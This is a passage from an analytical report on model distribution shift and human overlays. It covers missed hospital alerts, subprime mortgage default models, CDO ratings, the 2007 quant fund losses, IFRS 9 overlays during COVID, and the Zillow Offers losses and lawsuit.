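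Individual users may also fail to notice missing alerts because alerts come at irregular intervals. Suppose a pediatrician gets the lead alert once a week on average, at random times. Even if the alert worked, the pediatrician would have a 37% chance of getting none in a particular week and a 5% chance of getting none for three weeks. The pediatrician would therefore have little reason to suspect a fault until about three weeks had passed without an alert, and would notice the gap only if they were keeping track of that one alert. Across the hospital, an average of 208 lead alerts a day were missing, so an automatic daily count would have revealed the fault almost at once.

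Staff also have less reason to complain about a missing alert than about an unnecessary one. Unnecessary alerts interrupt their work, as the nurses at Michigan found when the sepsis alerts surged. A missing alert leaves them with one less to click through, which they may even welcome if they dismiss most alerts anyway.

In the 2018 study, Wright and colleagues describe an outage at a hospital that used an outside service to check whether orders for scans were appropriate. A connection failed, and for four days doctors saw none of the service's alerts, which normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day. The hospital received no complaints and learned of the failure from automatic monitoring, which had detected the drop to zero.

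This frequently used alert failed completely, which should be much easier to notice than a partial decline, such as the drop in prompts at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. If nobody complains when 1,000 alerts a day disappear, a hospital can't expect complaints about a partial decline.

### Who finds the malfunctions

Users do find many of the malfunctions that hospitals know about. In the 2016 study, Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of a hospital's clinical software. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four said they had found malfunctions through user reports, nine through ongoing testing, and six through reviews of how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little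 or no confidence.

The 2018 study gives a similar picture:

| How the malfunction came to light | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Report from a user | 37 |
| Review of how often alerts appeared | 17 |
| Review of override comments | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Other | 4 |

Most of the user reports appear to have come spontaneously from ordinary staff. Users were much more likely to report false alerts than missing ones. Of the 68 malfunctions, 33 were false alerts and 18 were missing alerts, but we can't tell from these numbers whether false alerts are more common or whether people detect missing alerts less often.

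The researchers' method of collecting cases also favors user reports, because most came from interviews, in which staff could describe only malfunctions they already knew about. When the researchers examined daily alert counts from five record systems at four organizations, they found several faults that nobody had known about.

Both studies include only malfunctions that somebody eventually found. Users reported 54% of the 68 cases, but if there were as many undiscovered malfunctions as known ones, user reports would cover 27% of the total. The survey's 29 respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so they may not be typical.

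Many of the faults were also unlike distribution shift. In 37 of the 68 cases, the alert had never worked properly, often because someone had designed or built the rule incorrectly. The 16 cases closest to distribution shift were those in which codes or values in the data changed but the rule did not. One hospital's software began to store weights in kilograms instead of pounds. Another hospital's laboratory gave a new thyroid test a new code, so an alert kept recommending the test for patients who had just had it.

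A predictive model that received values in the wrong units or missed a test result could fail in the same way, but its users might find the error harder to recognize. Anyone can see that a baby boy does not need a mammogram, but an inflated risk estimate can look reasonable, as in the pneumonia example. Users would therefore probably report fewer errors from a model than from a broken rule.

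## Financial models and human adjustments in the crises of 2007–2008 and 2020

In finance, people often correct models with overlays, which are manual adjustments to the models' output for whole portfolios. Researchers can sometimes compare the results, such as ratings or loss provisions, with what happened later. By the height of each crisis, it was obvious that conditions had changed. It is less clear whether people noticed early enough, understood the cause, or made adjustments that were more accurate than the models' original output.

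### Mortgage models after lenders stopped asking questions

A lender has two kinds of information about a borrower. *Hard information* is what the lender can document and pass on, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns but cannot prove to an outsider, for example that the borrower may soon lose her job.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines US subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, from 1997 to 2006. Over this period, lenders sold more and more of these loans to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors saw only the hard information, so they paid the same for a loan whether or not the lender had checked anything else. Lenders that expected to sell their loans therefore had little reason to pay for further checks.

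In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants have the same credit score, and 10 of them would default if given a loan. A loan officer interviews them all and turns down five of those 10. The lender makes the other 95 loans, of which 5.3% default, so a model fitted to those loans predicts a 5.3% default rate for that score. If the lender then drops the interviews and lends to all 100, 10% default, but the model still predicts 5.3%.

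This is concept shift, although the applicants have not changed. The loan officer's judgment had helped make the model accurate, and the model's inputs do not show that the lender has stopped using that judgment.

In an earlier draft, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. This suggests that lenders had largely stopped using other information to tell borrowers apart.

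The researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. They then used it to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006, when that share averaged about 70%. The model predicted too few defaults for every year. For example, it predicted that about 6.1% of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information matters most.

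Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans helped, but not enough:

| Year of the loans | Shortfall in predicted default rate, model fitted to 1997–2000 | Shortfall, model refitted each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points |

Nobody could have achieved even these improvements at the time, because the refitted model for 2006 used loans made as late as 2005, and nobody would know the two-year outcomes of those loans until 2007.

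Falling house prices explain part of the error in the later years. But the model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues both refitted the model and allowed for later changes in house prices, about half of the error remained.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the full explanation. They tested default models on US mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and found that predictions could also be very inaccurate after 2008, when this kind of securitization had almost disappeared. Machine-learning methods had the same problem as traditional regression. Kiefer and Mayock argue that defaults depend on what happens after the lender makes the loan, and that how those events relate to the facts on the application changes over time. Training on a mix of economic conditions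 generally made regression models more stable, but did little for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

These explanations differ in what a person could have noticed. An examiner could have discovered that lenders had stopped checking soft information by asking a few loan officers what they still checked, but those conversations could not have revealed what house prices would do next.

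Loan officers presumably knew they were asking fewer questions, but they had no evident reason to tell the investors who relied on the models. Investors who looked at the inputs would have seen conflicting signs. The average credit score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, which made them look safer, while the share of loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% to about 45%. Comparing predicted and actual defaults would have been more useful, because by the end of 2003 it could have shown that a model fitted to the earlier loans was underestimating defaults on loans from 2001.

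The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) corrected its own model in November 2007, raising predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. By then, an index tied to AAA-rated subprime securities had been falling since July. The correction may also have been too small. In Rajan and colleagues' model, a 60% increase would have raised the average prediction for 2004 loans from 6.1% to 9.8%, still well below 13.9%. S&P's model was different, so this is only a rough indication.

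### Adjustments to credit ratings

Investors in mortgages also relied on the judgment of rating agencies. A *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of loans or securities divided into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the AAA tranche last. A rating agency's model estimates how large the AAA tranche can be without exceeding a very small risk of default, but the agency's committee can approve a different size.

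Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the model's output with the ratings one of the top agencies actually gave 916 CDOs. In a 2009 draft, they report that the model would have allowed an average of 63.4% of each CDO to be rated AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. This 12.1-point difference was in effect an overlay, and the adjustment enlarged the AAA tranche in 84% of cases.

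Suppose a CDO of average size loses 30% of its value. Under the model's AAA share, the lower tranches make up 36.6% of the pool and absorb the whole loss. Under the actual share, they make up only 24.5%, so AAA investors lose the remaining 5.5% of the pool's value, or about 7% of their money.

The agencies had said they considered factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency credit. These factors explained very little of the adjustments. The best predictor was the model's output. The agency added 26.8 percentage points where the AAA tranches allowed by the model were smallest, at 42.6% on average, and essentially nothing where they were largest. The adjustments therefore removed much of the difference between risky and safe CDOs that the model had identified.

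CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely. An adjustment 10 points larger was associated with 21% to 38% higher odds of a more severe downgrade by July 2009, depending on which other factors Griffin and Tang controlled for. If analysts had been adding useful information, larger upward adjustments should not have predicted worse results.

The adjustments do not explain most of the collapse, however. The CDOs with the smallest average adjustments had the most downgrades:

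| What the CDO held | Average addition to the AAA share | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
| Loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |

Mortgage CDOs would probably have done badly even if the agency had followed its model exactly, because the model relied on assumptions about mortgage quality and how likely the mortgages were to default together. Human judgment did not correct those assumptions and generally added a smaller error in the same direction.

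The agency may have noticed a problem in 2007. Until about April of that year, more than 90% of its AAA tranches had met only the default standard it published for AA, a lower rating. New CDOs then began to meet the published AAA standard, but the agency continued to apply the looser standard to older ones. Although the agency had tightened this part of its process, its analysts' upward adjustments to the model's results for new CDOs averaged 18.2 points in 2007, the highest since at least 2003.

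Competition for business may be one reason. The banks that assembled CDOs could run the rating agencies' software themselves, and if they disliked a proposed rating, they could pay a small fee and go to another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Analysts who wanted to correct for a weakening housing market would have had to shrink the AAA tranche and risk losing the customer.

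### When other users cause the shift

In August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds suddenly lost money. These funds used models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, so that their returns would not depend on whether the whole market rose or fell. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. The largest fund at Tykhe Capital, a New York firm, lost about 20% in the first days of the month.

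Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that the funds themselves caused the losses. In their account, at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to repay lenders after losses in another market. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and when it bought back shares it had bet against, it pushed up the prices of shares those funds had bet against too. The similar funds then lost money and also had to sell.

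Borrowing makes this process much stronger. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and borrows $500 million to hold $600 million of shares, and its lenders limit its holdings to six times its own money. If the shares fall by 3%, the fund loses $18 million. Its remaining $82 million supports only $492 million of shares, but it still holds $582 million. It must sell $90 million of shares, five times what it lost, and each sale pushes prices down further for funds with similar models.

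The relation between the models' inputs and returns shifted. Shares that looked cheap usually rose, but for a few days they fell because so many funds were selling them. Each fund's historical data came from a period when fewer people used similar models, so testing a model on that data could not show how dangerous the crowding had become.

Managers could hardly have missed losses this large, but the cause was much harder to diagnose. Khandani and Lo at first thought that some of the professionals involved knew what had happened. In a follow-up (Khandani and Lo, 2008), they concluded that even those professionals may not have been fully aware of what was going on around them. Managers could see their own fund's losses but not other funds' positions.

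Khandani and Lo's follow-up study used simulated portfolios and records of about 805 million share trades. Portfolios of shares that looked cheap had declined steadily since July 2007, though this seemed unremarkable at the time. The first sharp episode lasted only 45 minutes, on the morning of August 1. Khandani and Lo warn that their evidence is indirect because hedge funds do not disclose their trades.

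On August 10, the strategies rebounded strongly. Suppose a fund has $100 million, loses 20% in three days and then gains 20% on the fourth. A manager who keeps every position ends with $96 million, one who sells half just before the rebound ends with $88 million, and one who sells everything ends with $80 million. If the fund had instead lost another 20% on the fourth day, they would have ended with $64 million, $72 million and $80 million, respectively. On the third evening, all three managers would have known that something was badly wrong, but not whether to hold or sell.

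In the simulations, traders who could hold their positions longer during that week earned more. The benefit of holding over a longer period is less clear, since funds seem to have kept selling until the end of 2007. Many managers also had to sell because of demands from their lenders or their own rules on losses. A sale could be the right decision for one fund but make the fall worse for the rest.

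### UK banks' models in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic affected many banks' models at the same time. The Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020 (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*). The survey covered 26 banks, which held around 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?*). More than a third of them, so at least nine, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Finextra, *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*).

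The survey shows that some banks noticed a problem within months. It can't show how many models got worse, because a bank that had missed a decline would have reported none. August 2020 was also too early to judge predictions of default within a year, and many borrowers were on payment holidays, which let them postpone payments without being recorded as late. Banks could already have seen that inputs had changed, or that a model whose predictions can be checked quickly, such as one that detects fraud, had become less accurate.

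Banks maintained or increased their use of machine learning, and half of them expected it to become more important because of the pandemic.

### How an overlay changes a loss estimate

Banks need an estimate of loan losses long before they know how many borrowers will default. Under IFRS 9, an accounting standard used in Europe and many other countries, they must set money aside for expected losses. A simple version of the calculation is

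expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost after default × amount owed.

Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to hotels. Its model gives a 2% chance of default in the next year, and the bank usually loses 40% of a loan that defaults. It sets aside 0.02 × 0.40 × €1 billion, or €8 million.

A lockdown then closes the hotels. The model relies on missed payments, but the bank has granted payment holidays, so few payments are missed and the estimate stays at 2%. The bank's managers know the hotels have no guests, so they judge that the true risk is 6%. That calls for €24 million, so they add an overlay of €16 million.

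They are clearly right that the risk has risen. Whether the overlay helps depends on how many hotels eventually default:

| Hotels that default | Actual loss | Error of the model alone | Error with the overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €12 million | €4 million too low | €12 million too high |
| 4% | €16 million | €8 million too low | €8 million too high |
| 6% | €24 million | €16 million too low | None |

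If 3% of the hotels default, the managers adjusted in the right direction, but their estimate is three times as far from the actual loss as the model's. In general, an adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the correction needed. Banks may still prefer to overestimate losses, because setting aside too little can threaten the bank, while setting aside too much mainly reduces reported profit and capacity to lend.

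An overlay may also have to change how the bank classifies the loans. IFRS 9 requires the bank to provide for defaults expected in the next 12 months, or over the rest of the loan's life if its risk has risen significantly. If the hotel loans have five years left and a 2% risk of default each year, the total risk is just under 10%. Ignoring repayments and interest, reclassifying all the loans would raise the provision from €8 million to about €38 million, even with the yearly risk unchanged.

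Banco de España's *Risk coverage through IFRS 9 overlays* stresses that a bank should also consider an identifiable risk when it classifies loans, if that risk affects the chance of default. Managers who add a lump sum for hotels but leave every hotel loan in the lowest-risk class have not applied their reasoning to the classification. Banks can also classify loans as riskier than they are. In March 2020, the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England told banks that a payment holiday should not automatically count as a sign that a loan had deteriorated.

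### What supervisors have found about overlays

Since the pandemic, supervisors have pressed banks to improve their overlays, especially for risks with little history in the data. In *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the European Central Bank repeated an earlier review of the same banks, using end-2023 figures, to see whether their practices had improved. According to the consultancy KPMG (2024), the 2024 review found progress in some areas, but many banks still set aside too little for new risks or nothing at all.

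This failure differs from the one in the hotel example. By the end of 2023, the war in Ukraine and the rise in inflation had been public knowledge for well over a year. Bank managers must have known about them, but many had apparently not made adequate provisions. The problem persists. *Novel Challenges from “Novel Risks”* (2026), a paper by the consultancy d-fine, lists these risks among the ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028. Both consultancies advise banks on such matters, so they have some reason to emphasize the shortcomings.

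To judge whether an overlay was accurate, somebody has to compare it with the losses that followed. Checking that a bank has one, and how it arrived at the amount, is not enough. Even after the comparison, the answer may be unclear. Suppose managers see a one-in-four chance that 10% of the hotels default and a three-in-four chance that 2% do. The expected default rate is 4%, so they set aside €16 million. If only 2% default, the loss is €8 million and the provision looks twice as large as needed, although the estimate may have been reasonable. A fair test needs many overlays from different banks and years.

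Government support makes the comparison even harder. If a wage subsidy keeps hotels in business, the overlay will look excessive, but managers who set it in March 2020 could not have known how generous the support would be or how long it would last.

### Using overlays to smooth profits

Because nobody can check an overlay immediately, managers can also use it to make profits look steadier. Suppose a bank earns €100 million before provisions in one year and €80 million in the next, and needs to set aside €10 million in each. It should report profits of €90 million and €70 million. If it adds an unnecessary overlay of €10 million in the first year and releases it in the second, it reports €80 million in both years, and investors don't see that its earnings fell.

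The paperwork for this overlay could look much like the paperwork for a sincere one. Managers can say in the first year that the outlook is uncertain, and in the second year that the danger has passed.

Researchers can test for smoothing by checking whether overlays rise when profits before provisions are high, among banks with similar loans and risks. An overlay that responds only to risk should not depend on the bank's earnings. The test is imperfect because a bank with high earnings may have made riskier loans in ways outsiders cannot see.

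Banks that wanted to smooth their profits would have had reason to keep overlays small in 2020, when many banks' profits were low. But if investors already expect a terrible year, managers may instead be tempted to blame the pandemic for a very large provision and report better results when they release the money later. A large overlay in 2020 followed by a large release in 2021 could therefore reflect honest caution, unexpected government support or an attempt to flatter later profits, and the size and timing of the provision are not enough to identify which.

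### Where stock analysts have an edge

Better evidence for human judgment comes from stock analysts, because researchers can check thousands of their forecasts against results. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. The model beat most analysts and did best where there was a great deal of public information. Analysts did better where a forecast required knowledge of how an institution works, such as when a company was in financial distress or its value lay mostly in intangible assets like patents and brands.

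This supports the claim that professionals know relevant things that a model does not. Their advantage with distressed companies is especially relevant because a crisis produces many of them. But a general crisis differs from one company's trouble in an ordinary year. An analyst may have learned from dozens of earlier bankruptcies how a troubled company renegotiates its debts, but in March 2020 nobody had an earlier global lockdown to learn from.

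Cao and colleagues also gave the analysts' forecasts to the model as an input. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports that the combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts and did better than the model alone in most years. It also made substantially fewer extreme errors, which matter most to a bank or an investor in a crisis.

In this arrangement, the analysts supply a forecast, and the model weights it in the final output according to how useful such forecasts have been. A rating committee or bank manager instead starts with the model's output and decides how far to depart from it. The study is therefore good evidence that people have useful information, but weaker evidence that they should be free to override a model.

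If a distribution shift suddenly makes analysts' forecasts more or less informative relative to the model's other inputs, the combined model will keep giving them the old weight until someone retrains it.

### Why the size of a correction is harder to judge

A person can learn that a crisis has begun from a single piece of news, such as a lockdown or the failure of a large bank. But on that day no one yet knows how severe the crisis will be, which borrowers it will affect, or what governments and other lenders will do next, and the right size of a correction depends on all three.

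Past data are less useful than their volume suggests. A bank may have records of 100,000 loans that went through one recession, but those loans were all subject to the same interest rates, unemployment and government policies. The records show precisely how borrowers fared in that recession, but they are close to a single observation of how bad a recession can be. If defaults doubled in one recession and quadrupled in another, a manager facing a third has little basis for choosing between the two figures. Managers who set overlays also get little feedback, for the same reasons as loan officers.

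When the evidence allows a wide range of defensible answers, people can choose the one that suits them without saying anything they know to be false. Rating analysts could satisfy a customer with a larger AAA tranche. Bank managers can report steadier profits. A business that wants to grow, as Zillow did when it used a pricing model to buy houses, can justify higher offers. The traders behind JPMorgan's 2012 "London Whale" loss benefited from a model that made their positions look less risky.

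Incentives also make errors harder to average out. If 20 banks honestly estimate how many hotels will default, some will guess too high and others too low, and much of the error will cancel across the banking system. But if all 20 gain by guessing low, their errors will add up, and the obvious check, comparing one bank's overlay with its competitors', will show nothing unusual.

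## Zillow Offers and the adjustments to its pricing model

In 2018 Zillow, a US company best known for its real estate website, began buying and reselling houses through its Zillow Offers service. In November 2021, after heavy losses, it announced it would close the service. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, while investors suing it blame managers who raised its offers above the prices set by its model and analysts.

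### How a forecast became an offer

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which investor Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of shareholders, describes how Zillow priced homes. Zillow usually started with the Zestimate, its computer estimate of a home's current value. Pricing analysts adjusted this figure, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then offered the owner the resale price it expected. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs.

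Zillow planned to make money from fees and aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home before interest. On a $400,000 home, that allowed a loss of up to $8,000, but a forecast 5% too high could cost $20,000.

The forecast had to be accurate three to six months ahead. The average US homeowner keeps a home for more than ten years, according to Fortune (2021), and can often wait for prices to recover from a bad year. Zillow needed to sell quickly because every unsold home cost it interest, taxes and maintenance.

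### From missed targets to closure

House prices rose fast in early 2021, and Zillow's offers were too low to attract as many sellers as it wanted. In May, it told investors that purchases were behind plan while it refined its models to catch up with prices. However, it earned much more than it had intended on the homes it sold.

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Return on homes sold, before interest |
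|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 1,965 | +5.5% |
| April to June | 3,805 | 2,086 | +5.8% |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 | – |
| October to December | 8,594 | – | −5% to −7% (company forecast) |

The figures for the first half of the year come from Zillow's shareholder letters and earnings calls, as quoted in the complaint. The complaint also gives the number of homes bought in the last quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported the third-quarter purchases and sales.

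In June, Zillow launched a new version of the Zestimate. In its August shareholder letter, the company attributed its record purchases partly to better pricing models and predicted that returns on new purchases would move closer to the 2% range.

By then the housing market was cooling. An article in Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that year-over-year growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 later fell from 48% in May to about 3%. The May figure probably exaggerates the boom because the pandemic had depressed sales in May 2020. The figures also count sales, so they don't show how much price growth slowed.

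On October 18, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing a backlog of renovations. In its November 2 results, Zillow (2021) said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, which was about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, or 8% of that quarter's average sale price. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

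### Zillow's explanation

In its earnings call the same day, Zillow (2021) attributed the closure mainly to forecasting. Chief executive Rich Barton said the company had misjudged prices in both directions, by larger margins than its models allowed. He mentioned the pandemic, the temporary freeze in the housing market and the unprecedented rise in prices that followed. Zillow could have treated these as rare events and adjusted its models, but Barton thought it would be naive to expect no more such shocks.

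Barton also cited the renovation backlog, which exposed Zillow to price changes for longer, and the small number of customers the service reached. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold their home to Zillow. His April 2022 *Letter to Shareholders* gave similar reasons for the closure. Neither the letter nor the prepared remarks on the call mention overlays.

### The investors' allegations

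The investors first sued Zillow two weeks after it announced the closure. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, they accused the company of hiding how unpredictable house prices were, which is close to Zillow's own explanation of what had gone wrong. By May 2022 they had a different theory, based on press reports and interviews with five former employees.

They allege that in early 2021 Zillow began an initiative called "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up with its purchase targets and its larger rival, Opendoor. A senior vice president reportedly called the shortfall in purchases a "code red". Managers then added overlays to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had calculated.

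A former senior data scientist said that the first overlay, around the end of May, raised offers by about 4% on average, and that by July the total was 7% to 8%. A former pricing analyst said he had seen additions from an "Offer Calibration System" since March. They started at around $10,000, and the largest he remembered was $100,000. They affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September.

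It is unclear how much of this was human judgment. The analyst believed the additions reflected where Zillow's machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, though he could not give a specific basis for that belief. If he was right, some of what the investors call an override was a second forecast.

Zillow also allegedly made its offers more attractive by subtracting less for repairs. Because it did less work on each home and paid contractors lower rates, many of them refused its jobs. One manager said that about 700 homes in his market were awaiting renovation in June and about 1,000 in September.

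### What the court decided

In December 2022, a federal court in Washington State largely refused to dismiss the case. Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* explains that the court held that Zillow's statements about its algorithms could have misled investors if the company was applying human-driven overlays at the time. The court dismissed one claim, about a statement that some improvements were "durable", because the law protects certain statements about the future.

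At this stage, a court asks whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the court did not find that Zillow had overpaid because of overlays. It allowed the case to proceed as a class action in August 2024, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reported in July 2026 that a judge had set the trial for September 2027.

A verdict may not settle why Zillow lost money, because the central legal question is whether the company misled investors. A jury could find that it misled them even if the overlays were a reasonable response to rising prices, or clear it even if the overlays caused most of the losses.

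### When a correct overlay becomes wrong

In a hypothetical example, a company buys homes that are worth $300,000 each today. Its fees cover its costs, so it breaks even if it resells a home for the price it paid. Its pricing model forecasts a 2% rise in prices before resale, so the company offers $306,000.

Prices are actually rising by 8%, so the company resells each home for $324,000 and makes $18,000. But most owners can get more elsewhere, and it buys only 100 homes a month. Managers therefore add an overlay of $18,000. The offer now matches the resale price, and the company buys 300 homes a month. Then price growth slows to 2%:

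| Price rise before resale | Model's offer ($306,000) | Offer with the overlay ($324,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 homes a month, gain of $18,000 each | 300 homes a month, break even |
| 2% | 300 homes a month, break even | 900 homes a month, loss of $18,000 each |

The overlay is now too high by exactly as much as the model was too low. The low offer lost customers but still made $1.8 million a month, while the high one loses $16.2 million a month because so many more owners accept it. If homes take four months to resell, the company will have bought 3,600 of them before it sees the first loss, and will lose $64.8 million on them.

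Purchases provide an earlier warning, because they triple when the market slows even though the offer has not changed. But managers trying to meet a purchase target may see the increase as a success.

### Applying the example to Zillow

Zillow's results fit this example quite well, if the data scientist's estimate of the overlays is right. Zillow bought the homes it sold in the second quarter for 87.1% of their resale price, and its return on them was 5.8%. Paying 7% to 8% more for those homes would have reduced the return by six to seven percentage points, to a loss of about 1% or less. That is within the 2% target, so the full overlay would have been about the right size if spring conditions had lasted.

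Zillow instead expected to lose 5% to 7% on homes sold in the last quarter. Without overlays of this size, those homes would have returned between a 1% loss and a 2% gain. The original prices were therefore too low in the spring but about right by the autumn. Zillow could not necessarily have bought the same homes at those prices, because many owners would have refused.

By this estimate, the overlays account for half to two-thirds of the fall in returns. Slower price growth, smaller deductions for repairs and longer waits before resale could explain the rest. The calculation is rough because Zillow also changed the Zestimate in June and the overlay estimate comes from one unnamed witness.

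### Three readings of the case

The first reading, that the model failed, is clearly right about early 2021, when the model priced homes too low. Zillow also publicly forecast at the start of the pandemic that house prices would fall, but they rose, according to an article in Fortune (2021). If the alleged overlays were as large as the data scientist said, though, the original model's failure cannot explain most of the later losses.

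Alternatively, managers may have corrected a real shift and then kept the correction too long. The data scientist said that monthly meetings in early 2021 covered the model's underestimates of price growth. The size of the overlays also fits this explanation. Zillow's optimism about prices may have been sincere, since its public forecast for the coming year was higher than those of several other firms, according to an October article in Fortune (2021).

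It is also possible that purchase targets drove the change, and the repair deductions are the best evidence for this. If the model underestimates price growth, that justifies a higher forecast, but not a smaller deduction for a damaged roof. When the data scientist asked whether the company was overpaying, his supervisor allegedly answered that the company's appetite for risk had increased.

In the spring, managers would have raised offers whether they wanted accurate prices or more homes, so offers from that period don't show which motive mattered more. The two motives should have led to different choices once price growth slowed. The analyst said that additions became more common through September, which suggests that volume mattered more, although managers may have been slow to see the change because homes took months to resell. The data scientist thought that the overlays stayed in place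 even after Zillow knew it would meet its target, which suggests that nobody had decided when to remove them.

I think the most likely explanation combines the last two readings: Zillow had a good reason to raise its offers, but its purchase targets made it reluctant to lower them again. Its internal records could test this:

| Reading | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The model failed | Homes resold for less than the model had forecast before any overlay |
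| Managers corrected a real shift and then overshot | Overlays were largest in cities where the model had been furthest too low |
| Purchase targets drove the change | Overlays were largest in cities where purchases were furthest behind target |

This test may be possible because the overlays reportedly differed between regions. Records of how managers chose each overlay would also help, and so would rivals' results on homes bought in the same cities and weeks. If Opendoor lost as much on similar homes, the slowing market would explain Zillow's losses better than anything specific to Zillow.

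The evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Zillow's executives had reason to blame the market, and the investors' lawyers chose which former employees to quote. The press reports may not be independent of these accounts, because they also rely on unnamed current and former employees, some of whom may be the same people.

Even if every allegation is true, we cannot infer from the Zillow case how often overlays go wrong, because the case became public as a result of Zillow's large losses. It is more useful as a detailed example of how an adjustment can become harmful and what companies should record so that others can judge the adjustment.

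### The employees who objected

If the employees' accounts are accurate, front-line users noticed the overpayments and reported them. The former pricing analyst could not change the amounts the system added to his valuations. He told his manager that these additions were distorting prices, but she did not follow up. Other analysts complained to the machine-learning team, which insisted the system was working correctly.

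The analyst also reviewed homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days and always concluded that they would have sold at his original price. This is weak evidence because he was judging his own work and looking only at unsold homes. Some of the complaints may also have been premature. Prices were still rising fast in April and May, so an offer that looked too high to an analyst might have been reasonable.

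On October 4, analysts at RBC Capital Markets cited price cuts in Phoenix as they warned that Zillow had probably paid too much for many homes. KeyBanc, another investment bank, later found that Zillow had listed 66% of its homes for less than it had paid.

Zillow's managers could have made the same comparison earlier. But they had allegedly chosen to pay more, so they may not have seen complaints about high prices as new information. Bank guidance addresses this problem through effective challenge.

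### How Zestimates affect the prices they predict

Zillow's public estimates can influence the market they are supposed to measure. Owners may look at the Zestimate when they set an asking price. Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones, so an error could spread through a neighborhood.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured the effect of Zestimates on home prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They used three updates to the algorithm in 2019, which suddenly changed many Zestimates for reasons unrelated to any change in the homes. This let them separate the Zestimate's effect from that of a home's attractiveness, which tends to raise both the Zestimate and the price. A 1% increase in the Zestimate raised the asking price by 0.733% on average. Once a home was on the market,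 a 1% increase in the Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, with the asking price held constant.

Since both effects are smaller than 1%, errors shrink as they pass through the market. Suppose a Zestimate is 10% too high, which makes the asking price 7.3% too high. Even if a similar home's Zestimate were then also 7.3% too high, the next asking price would be only 5.4% too high, and the one after that 3.9%. In practice the error should shrink faster, because Zillow averages several comparable homes.

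Errors also faded in Fu and colleagues' simulations. The researchers then found that just after the US declared a national emergency in March 2020, prices were unusually high in some zip codes and unusually low in others, beyond what lasting changes in the market could explain. These differences disappeared within a few months.

The study does not cover Zillow's purchases or the alleged overlays. Averaging works less well against an overlay because an overlay pushes many prices in the same direction. Even so, the effect on the wider market was probably small. If Zillow bought one in 20 comparable homes at 7% above the home's value, the average price of all 20 would rise by 0.35%.

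The feedback may have mattered more for how Zillow judged its own accuracy. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price was within 1% of Zillow's offer. But the Zestimate may have influenced both figures, and the comparison excludes the homes that Zillow bought. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company can lose money on the homes it buys even if its model is accurate on average.

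## Effective challenge and ongoing monitoring in bank guidance

At Zillow, analysts who thought the company was overpaying reportedly had to complain to their own managers or to the team that ran the pricing system. To avoid this arrangement, US bank supervisors want each model examined by people who neither built it nor gain from its results, and who have enough standing to get it changed. The model's users still supply information, but supervisors do not rely on them alone to discover that it is failing.

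### The 2011 guidance

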